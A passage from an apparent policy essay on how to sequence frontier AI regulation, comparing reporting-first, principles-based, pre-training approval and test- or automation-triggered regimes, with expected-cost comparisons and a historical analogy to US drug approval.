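| Reports and standards, then enforcement | Slow enough for reports to arrive before serious harm | Understand the reports and update standards quickly |
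| Principles, then detailed rules | Fast at first, then steadier | Judge whether a developer's methods are adequate |
| Approval before training or release | Slow enough for a review of each model | Define what counts as safe and check the evidence |
| Stricter duties once tests find a capability | Any speed, if the tests find the capability first | Run reliable tests or check the developer's |
| Duties once AI makes compliance cheap | Compliance tools arrive before the danger | Confirm that the tools work |

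Anderljung and colleagues call for reporting, standards and enforcement, which suggests an order for introducing them, although the paper gives no timetable. Standard-setting bodies could use the reports to decide what to require, and authorities could then enforce the standards with penalties or licences. The paper's initial list of standards includes risk assessments, outside scrutiny and monitoring after release. Stricter ideas, such as avoiding large jumps in capability from one model to the next, need more work than these.

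This order resembles disclosure first in the two-period example, so it suits moderate harms that develop gradually. The American state laws have begun similarly. But Anderljung and colleagues also warn that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. If the first report of one comes after release, officials may have no time to write a standard. A law could reduce this problem by attaching consequences to risk assessments from the start. Under the paper's proposed standards, the result would determine whether the developer could release a model freely, with safeguards or not at all.

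*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with principles, meaning binding but general duties. A principle might require frontier systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might prescribe a particular protocol for testing them. The paper favours principles at first because rules, though easier to enforce and more certain for developers, can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. It recommends combining the principles with close oversight by regulators and outside parties and an urgent effort to build up regulators' capacity. The duties would probably become more detailed over time.

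The main assumption here is that regulators can recognise good safety work before they can write detailed rules for it. This may be true when a developer has to explain its methods and an expert can question them. But a regulator that lacks the expertise to design a test may also fail to notice that a developer's test is weak. Without that oversight, a general principle would let developers decide for themselves what is safe enough.

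Schuett and colleagues list other assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and that developers are best placed to invent new safety methods but lack the right incentives. They accept that more detailed rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong, and that some duties could be detailed from the start. Incident reporting is a good candidate, because a regulator needs little technical knowledge to check whether a report arrived within 72 hours.

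### Approval before training or release

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a much stricter system, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model above a high compute threshold. To get it, the developer would have to submit a training schedule, estimates of how the model's capabilities would develop, and evidence of its safety and security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. If the model passed, the regulator would specify how the developer could release it and what safety measures must continue afterwards.

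This system starts before training, so it would also cover theft and escapes before release, but it needs a lot of preparation. The paper's most urgent recommendations are to improve tests, begin specifying when a model is ready for release, and get better at detecting and tracking the use of computing power. By the time approval begins, the government should also have stronger whistleblower protections, better ways to filter out safe models, and ways to keep developers' secrets secure. A legislature could therefore start with reporting while officials prepare for approval, as long as the dangers it wants to control do not arrive before approval begins.

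American drug approval also developed in steps, but disasters prompted them. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poison used as antifreeze killed more than 100 people. Its maker had tested only the flavour, appearance and fragrance. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe, but gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject them. After the thalidomide disaster, amendments in 1962 extended the limit to 180 days and required trials to show whether drugs worked. An approval system can therefore start weak and become stronger, but this history is a poor model for regulating a danger whose first disaster could kill many more people.

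A 180-day review would also be slow for AI, where a model typically leads for about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI's figures. As explained earlier, a fixed wait can make models less safe. Approval therefore seems best suited to a short list of severe dangers for which regulators already have good tests. A regulator could check for those before release and leave less serious problems to later reports.

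### Duties that wait for a test or a tool

Capability tests can also decide which models a law covers. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) include a sample bill that would fine anyone who exported, without authorization, the weights of a model that was trained with more than $10 million worth of compute and gave significant help with making a pathogen. Help would count as significant if it made a person without advanced training in synthetic biology 50% more likely to succeed, or halved the cost, compared with using the internet alone.

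A rule like this can keep up with fast progress if the test works, but current methods rely heavily on costly human experts. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore add an "automatability trigger". The bill would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found an automated system that could identify which models were covered. The system would have to be available to every regulated firm for no more than $10,000 per model, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1%.

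If only five models in 1,000 were dangerous, the testing system would flag about 15 even with a 1% error rate, and ten of those would be harmless. The sample bill therefore requires a readable summary of each result for people to review. O'Keefe and Frazier also point out that a criminal could use the testing system to train a model to be better at making pathogens.

### Does cheaper compliance change the order?

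O'Keefe and Frazier place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, but agree that AI is likely to make compliance cheaper. They expect AI agents to run safety tests, monitor for incidents and file reports. If compliance were cheap enough, a law could cover small developers without burdening them heavily. Developers would still have to pay for some things, such as guarding data centres and running tests that require people.

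Cheaper compliance is a reason to impose strict rules earlier. In the two-period example, suppose AI tools cut the cost of the strict rule from 10 to 4 in the second period. The strict rule then costs 14 in total, and starting with disclosure costs 1.8 + 0.2L, so the strict rule is better when L is above 61. Without the tools, the threshold is 85. If the tools already exist in the first period, it falls to 31.

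An automatability trigger instead delays the strict rule until the tools exist. With no rule in the first period and the cheaper strict rule in the second, the expected cost is 4 + 0.2L. Disclosure first with a reliable warning always has a lower expected cost, because disclosure is already cheap and may show that the strict rule is unnecessary. If the warning has only a 50% chance of arriving in time, waiting for the tools has a lower expected cost than disclosure first, the immediate strict rule or no rule when L is between 26 and 50.

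The trigger makes most sense for expensive tests of moderate dangers that ordinary reporting might miss. It makes little sense for the reports themselves, because developers can already produce them cheaply. For severe dangers, the harm from a period without protection outweighs what the tools would save.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a trigger could bring a law into force too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before the tools. Their sample bill also gives the Secretary of Commerce considerable discretion, so an official who opposed the rule could be slow to approve a tool. A latest start date would limit both delays, though it could force some developers to comply before compliance became cheap. Automation also gives no reason to postpone duties that mainly require waiting, such as a six-month wait before publishing a model's weights, because better software wouldn't shorten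 the wait.
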